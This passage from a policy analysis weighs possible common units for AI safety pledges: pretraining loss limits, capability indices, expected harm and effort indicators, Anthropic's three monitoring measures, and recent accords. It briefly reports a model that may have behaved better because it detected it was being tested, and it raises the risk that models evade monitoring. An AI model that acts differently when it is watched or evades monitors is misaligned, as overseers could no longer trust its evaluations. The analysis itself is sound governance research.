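The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison suggests that stronger pretraining helps, but it doesn't test the other half of the argument, that more reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model does harm.

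As loss falls, there is also a risk that models become harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing out the reasoning that a monitor would read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors too, and thinks limiting pretraining alone would be more dangerous.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of capability after training, such as the ECI. Developers would also track whether models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, because outsiders often can't use the strongest models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research.

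Even under Kaplan's proposal, developers can measure an index only once the model is finished, so they may discover that they have crossed a limit when the dangerous system already exists. They can measure loss earlier, before reinforcement learning begins, which is a good reason to use both.

### Whether a loss limit would still help

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow down.

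They show how easily a company could game the limit with a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. One Z in the test text would therefore make its loss infinite, though the model could still do nearly everything. Auditors would notice this trick, but there are subtler ones. Sometimes it would be unclear whether a company was cheating. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

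Larsen and colleagues also worry that unused advances could build up while a limit is in force. Suppose a limit of 0.70 holds for six months while researchers keep finding better methods at OpenAI's recent pace. When the limit ends, the next model could go straight to about 0.62. Somebody could also steal the methods in the meantime. Almost every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem, and Larsen and colleagues argue that the delay would still be worthwhile unless the later jump did more harm than the delay did good. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

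Ivanov's analysis gives a rough idea of how much a limit would slow progress. It covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall:

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The 95% range runs from 35 to 75%. The effect could well be smaller, because these companies were free to improve pretraining, and under a limit they would put more effort into everything else, as Kaplan fears. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

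In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that developers will soon have strong evidence that going past a limit is safe. This is probably the hardest part of the proposal. A shared test set can show when a company has reached 0.70, but Pachocki doesn't say who should decide when it may continue.

### Scales without equal steps

A limit requires only that a scale rank models correctly. Adding or trading pledges also requires that equal steps on the scale have equal effects. A cut from 100 to 90 tonnes of CO2 has the same effect as a cut from 50 to 40, but no capability scale has this property.

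Test scores show which model is better but not how much better it is. On a test of whether a model can make major scientific discoveries, a rise from 0% to 5% would change the world, while a rise from 50% to 55% would matter much less. On a test of basic arithmetic, the last few percentage points might matter most, because a model that is wrong 5% of the time is useless for accounting.

Combining many tests doesn't solve this. Under the formula for the index, ten more points always multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount, but they need not add the same amount of usefulness or danger. Time horizons have a more natural unit, but there are two ways to compare them. If three models have horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, each step is two doublings, but the first adds 3 hours and the second adds 12.

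The evidence suggests that neither reading matches how hard the steps are for AI. Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from their results on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks do get harder. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

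Measured progress can therefore differ greatly depending on the scale. In 2024, ECI growth sped up by 90%, but time horizon growth sped up by only 40%. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast, without a similar change in the ECI.

These differences would become a problem if countries could trade points. Suppose country A agrees to hold its best model at 140 on the index instead of 150 and sells the ten points to country B, which uses them to go from 180 to 190. The total is unchanged, but many developers can already build a model at 150 and nobody has built one at 190, so the trade gives up a common level of capability for a new and possibly dangerous one.

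Even if a capability scale had equal steps, adding up models' scores would not give a meaningful total. Degrees Celsius are equal steps, but two rooms at 20°C do not add up to 40°C. Likewise, two models that each score 150 are not equivalent to one that scores 300. A country could report only its best model's score, but then it would get no credit for holding back the others.

### Capability and risk

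Capability is more closely related to danger than compute is, but a very capable model can be fairly safe and a weaker one dangerous. Suppose one company keeps a model behind strong security and checks every request, and another lets anyone download a model with the same index score. The second model is much easier to misuse. If the first company improved its safeguards, the risk would fall, but its model's score would stay the same, so the company would earn no credit.

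A general score can also hide differences in the abilities that matter for risk. Two models that both score 150 might differ greatly in how well they can help someone make a virus, if one is better at biology and the other at mathematics. Governments worried about biological weapons would learn more from a biology test than from the index.

Loss is even less closely tied to any particular harm. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's window has the same weakness, because it is based on past surprises and doesn't identify the next danger. It is a reason for caution between 0.70 and 0.68, but a government can't use it to judge how much safer the world is at 0.71. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much of AI development is done by AI and to whether people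 are getting better at monitoring it.

### What a government could pledge

The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals concern limits that companies would adopt, with only a minor role for governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that discussing loss could further the safety standards companies had promised under the White House Accord, voluntary commitments they signed in September 2026.

A government could turn a company limit into a national pledge by promising that no developer under its jurisdiction will train a model past a given loss or index score until an agreed milestone is reached. Every country would promise the same ceiling, so nobody would need to add scores across countries. This would be a large commitment for the United States or China. A country without a frontier developer would give up nothing today, but its promise would still have some value because companies could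 not escape the ceiling by moving there.

Governments could also promise to make developers report the loss and index score of their strongest internal models, measured on a common test set. A smaller country could help write that test set, keep it secret or supply evaluators. These promises would make a capability ceiling easier to check, but they are services, which can't naturally be measured in index points.

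A stocktake could then report which frontier developers work under the ceiling and how close their best models are to it, but it could not show that one country had contributed twice as much as another.

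## Estimated harm and safety effort as units

Governments would limit compute or capability in order to prevent harm, so the most direct unit would be the harm itself. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose experts put the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, and think such a catastrophe would kill 10 million people. A country then tightens security around its strongest models, which cuts the chance to 1 in 2,000:

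Before: 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000 expected deaths a year

After: 10,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5,000 expected deaths a year

The country's contribution is 5,000 expected deaths avoided a year. This is an average over all possible outcomes. In nearly every year, the measure would save nobody, because no catastrophe would have happened without it.

Expected deaths, unlike index points, can be added across different dangers. Suppose a second country protects its power grid against an AI-assisted attack that would kill 100,000 people, cutting the yearly chance of such an attack from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. That avoids 1,000 expected deaths a year, so the two countries together avoid 6,000. Safeguards count too, even if the models stay just as capable.

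The calculation gets harder when two measures reduce the same risk. If a third country also halves the chance of the global catastrophe, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000, it avoids only 2,500 expected deaths, because the first country has already removed half the risk. The country that acts first therefore gets twice the credit for halving the risk. Governments could credit each country with 3,750 avoided deaths instead, but they would need to agree on a rule for this.

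### How risk models produce a number

AI companies' safety policies mostly avoid such estimates. A company tests whether a model has a dangerous ability and adds safeguards if it does. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that if nobody measures the risk, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and expressed the risk from each as expected economic damage per year:

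Expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the damage roughly doubles to $104 million (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

An attacker has to get through several steps in a row, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step. If an attack has five steps and each works 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 8% of the time. If AI raises each step to 70%, the attack succeeds 17% of the time.

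Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then linked the factors to two sets of cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they asked nine experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could complete a given test task. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop, then revised them.

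Expert estimates are slow to collect. One scenario required 50 sets from each expert, and only nine of the 43 people the researchers approached agreed to take part. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had an AI model play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the model's answers for plausibility.

To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible damage.

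In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated a higher risk with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Their estimates were much higher still for an AI that could complete all the test tasks. Models have improved a lot since late 2025, so the second set of estimates is probably closer to present conditions.

The experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack. Their quantity estimates diverged more as the test tasks got harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable AI. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The stated ranges don't reliably show how large the error is. An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the group should give a wider range, but some did this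 consistently and others hardly at all. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

Cybercrime is also one of the easier cases, because there are records of past attacks. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that some possible AI catastrophes have never happened and others have not even been imagined. Nobody can assign a probability to the second kind. Climate scientists have an easier task, since they can work with defined quantities such as temperature and sea level.

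Their remedy borrows from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and it specified the wind. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write AI scenarios in similar detail, and insurance underwriters independent of that team to estimate how likely and costly each would be. They expect this to reveal neglected dangers and calm some fears, because a disaster can look less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

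If a common unit were based on a list of possible catastrophes, the estimated risk could rise without any increase in the actual danger. Suppose the official list contains ten separate catastrophes, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1 in 1,000. If the writers think of five more that are equally likely, the total rises by half. Governments would then have to recalculate earlier years, as they do when they change a method in an emissions inventory.

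### When experts differ tenfold

Suppose everyone agrees that the first country's security measure halves the risk of a global catastrophe, but experts disagree about how large the risk was:

| Yearly chance before the measure | Expected deaths avoided a year | Chance of 30 years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 99.7% |

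A tenfold difference in the estimated risk changes the country's contribution tenfold. If the estimate is 1 in 1,000, its measure is worth five times as much as the second country's work on its power grid, but if the estimate is 1 in 10,000, it is worth half as much as that work.

The range for methane's 100-year factor is about 17 to 39, so the top is only 2.3 times the bottom. In the first example of national pledges, one country cut 0.2 Mt of methane and another cut 10 Mt of CO2. The methane cut is worth between 3.4 and 7.8 Mt CO2e across that range, so the second country contributed more whichever value is used.

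Scientists can also narrow methane's range by measuring the gas, but experience would do little to settle the disagreement about AI. Thirty years without a catastrophe would be some evidence against a risk of 1 in 100, but would barely help distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. Governments are also likely to change AI policy many times in that period, so the risk would not stay the same.

An agreed baseline would help with part of the problem. If every country used the same official figure for the risk of a global catastrophe, an error in that figure would affect all measures against the catastrophe equally and would not change their ranking. The error would still distort comparisons with measures against other dangers. Governments would also disagree about how much each measure reduced the risk, and a country that wanted more credit would have an incentive to claim that its measure had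 halved the risk when others thought it had cut it by 5%.

### The case against a single score

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the difficulties of quantifying AI risk. Numerical scores are easy to compare and add, but they can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. They are most misleading when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to divide up resources, which are the purposes of a common unit.

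Some harms, such as discrimination and violations of human rights, are hard to express as a quantity. A single risk may consist of many scenarios that affect one another, so one case can't represent them all. General standards for risk management call for comparable scales but don't require a single value. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a verbal rating such as "moderate", a matrix of probability and impact, or a probability distribution.

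One reply is that governments weigh these risks against each other anyway. Suppose a government spends €50 million on protection against engineered viruses instead of protection for its power grid. Unless it chose at random, it must think that the first programme prevents more harm, or that the harm it prevents matters more. If the government doesn't write down the weights it gives these risks, it still uses them, but they are harder for anyone to challenge. Murray and colleagues defend their uncertain estimates similarly, arguing that once the numbers are public, experts can find exactly where they disagree.

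The reply is a good argument for each government to publish its estimates, but a weaker one for a shared unit. Two governments can make different choices without agreeing on a weight, and they need a common weight only if they want to add their contributions together or trade them. They could publish the whole range of their estimates, which would partly answer the objection about false precision, but a pledge to avoid "between 500 and 50,000 expected deaths" would be almost impossible to enforce.

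### Counting effort

Governments could instead count what they and their companies do about safety. Effort is easier to observe than harm, and a government can promise it with some confidence. Each of the obvious indicators can rise without any fall in risk:

| Indicator | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | Euros a year | The research may duplicate other work or mostly improve products |
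| Compute for safety | Share of research compute | Companies can relabel other work as safety |
| Evaluator capacity | Number of qualified testers | Testers may get too little access |
| Incident reporting | Reports a year | Better reporting looks like more danger |
| Audits | Companies or models audited | The company may choose the auditor and the questions |

*Spending.* IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, calls for global funds for independent safety research. It says they should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development, but gives no percentage. Countries could easily pledge a percentage, but they would have to decide what counts as a larger contribution. If one country spends €40 billion on AI research and gives 1% of it to safety, and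 another spends €1 billion and gives 5%, the first provides €400 million and the second €50 million. The first also spends far more on the work that creates the risk.

*Compute.* A safety share depends on what a company calls safety. Westover and Sheffield deliberately define capabilities work broadly, but exempt narrow safety research. They suggest that auditors could drop this exemption if they find the definition too hard to apply. Narrow safety research would then count as capabilities work too, which might make a cap easier to enforce, but a safety indicator would miss even more of the safety effort.

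*Evaluators and audits.* The number of audits is a poor measure of what the auditors could see. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that in many early AI audits, the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Tests of only a model's answers also miss risks that deeper access might reveal, but developers worry that such access could expose their secrets. Only a few well-funded organisations have the staff and equipment for rigorous evaluations. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, lists of auditors that a regulator manages and rotates, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

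Even an auditor with unusually good access may be unable to show its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe which conclusions depended on the redacted material. A table of national contributions that counted audits would count this one the same as an audit whose evidence anyone could check.

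The main public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, and their records are hard to combine. Suppose a country has 100 serious incidents a year and its government learns of 10. The government then makes reporting compulsory, and a year later there are 80 incidents, of which it learns of 48. Reports have almost quintupled, although incidents have fallen by a fifth. A government that had pledged to reduce reported incidents would therefore have a reason not to make reporting compulsory.

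More generally, effort and risk can rise together because the danger can grow faster than safeguards improve. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to misuse its models for serious harm. With 1,000 attempts a year, 100 succeed. The company then doubles its safety budget and stops 95%, but its models have become more useful to criminals and the number of attempts has tripled, so 150 succeed. The extra spending helped, since 300 would have succeeded without it. But an indicator of effort would show only the increase in spending, not the growth in the danger.

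Climate agreements also track effort. Rich countries pledge climate finance in dollars without subtracting it from their emissions totals in CO2e. An AI agreement could likewise include a spending pledge without a formula for converting money into safety.

### Anthropic's three measures

In September 2026, days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic published three measures that it wants other developers to adopt. The technology journalist Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the reasons for each:

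- **AI-led research.** Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research and development AI does itself. The worry is that AI will move from helping researchers to making the important decisions, such as what to study next, and that people will understand the resulting models less well.
- **Oversight of agents.** AI agents carry out long tasks and can hand parts of them to other agents. Anthropic measures how well people can watch what the agents do on its systems and step in.
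- **Compute allocation.** Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and its division shows where a company's priorities lie.

Claude, Anthropic's AI, led 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026).

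The 6% means little without the total, as with a percentage cap on capabilities work. Suppose a company gives safety 6 of its 100 units of research compute, and a year later gives it 12 of 300. Safety compute has doubled, but its share has fallen to 4%, and compute for everything else has grown from 94 to 288 units. A government could truthfully report that safety effort had doubled or that its priority had fallen by a third.

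The measures also can't be added together. A rise in AI-led research probably means less human control and faster progress, while better oversight should reduce the danger from both. A single score would require deciding how much oversight must improve to offset a rise of ten percentage points in AI-led research, and nobody has a basis for that number.

These measures are more useful side by side. If the share of AI-led research rose from 26% to 50% while oversight stayed the same, outsiders would have good reason to worry, even without a formula to combine the two. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, who would have access similar to that of its own risk teams and would also report incidents. If other developers published the same measures with the same definitions, governments could at least compare companies.

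### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Current AI pledges have no common unit. The voluntary White House Accord, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but legal force alone would not make the promises measurable.

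The declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris in November, which the French presidency published as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is broader. Its signatories want common methods for testing models and closer agreement on how to classify incidents. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. One could count something for most of these promises:

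| Promise | Source | What one could count |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | White House Accord | Companies audited |
| Board oversight | White House Accord | Boards that review safety |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Paris Call | Systems tested, or seconds to stop a model |
| Published test findings | Paris Call | Models covered |
| Whistleblower channels | Paris Call | Countries that have one |

Each promise would need its own measure, since there is no sensible way to convert whistleblower channels into audits. Neither agreement sets a base year or an amount. The work on classifying incidents is probably the most useful step towards comparable figures, because two countries can't compare their incidents until they agree on what counts as one. But the text on Government.nl only recognises "the value of" aligning these definitions and sets no deadline.

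### How countries track climate adaptation

Adaptation, the part of climate policy that prepares for the effects of climate change, works without a common unit. Examples include sea walls, heat warnings and crops that survive drought. Unlike a cut in CO2, a sea wall in Bangladesh does nothing for a farmer in Mali, whatever conversion factor is used.

At COP30, the climate conference in Belém in November 2025, governments adopted 59 indicators for adaptation. They cover subjects such as water, food, health, ecosystems and infrastructure, and whether countries assess their risks, make plans and carry them out. Experts had proposed 100 indicators, but negotiators shortened and reworded the list late in the talks. At the closing session, several countries objected that some of the resulting indicators were hard to use.

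The indicators are voluntary, and governments don't intend them to rank countries. A two-year process to improve them runs until the 2027 conference in Addis Ababa. Countries can use them in their national reports, so the transparency reports due at the end of December 2026 should give an early sign of how many do.

Outcomes are hard to attribute to safety efforts in AI, and the same is true of climate adaptation. Flood deaths may fall because a country built better defences or because it had a dry year. A list of indicators can include both the defences and the deaths, so readers can judge one in light of the other. An AI list could also show the number of serious incidents alongside the strength of the reporting rules, and safety spending alongside the growth in capabilities.

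The drawback is that a list gives no overall score. If a country improves on 35 adaptation indicators and slips on 24, its government can emphasise the 35 and its critics the 24. UNEP can calculate how far pledges fall short of the 1.5°C goal, but nobody can calculate in the same way how far the world still is from being adapted.
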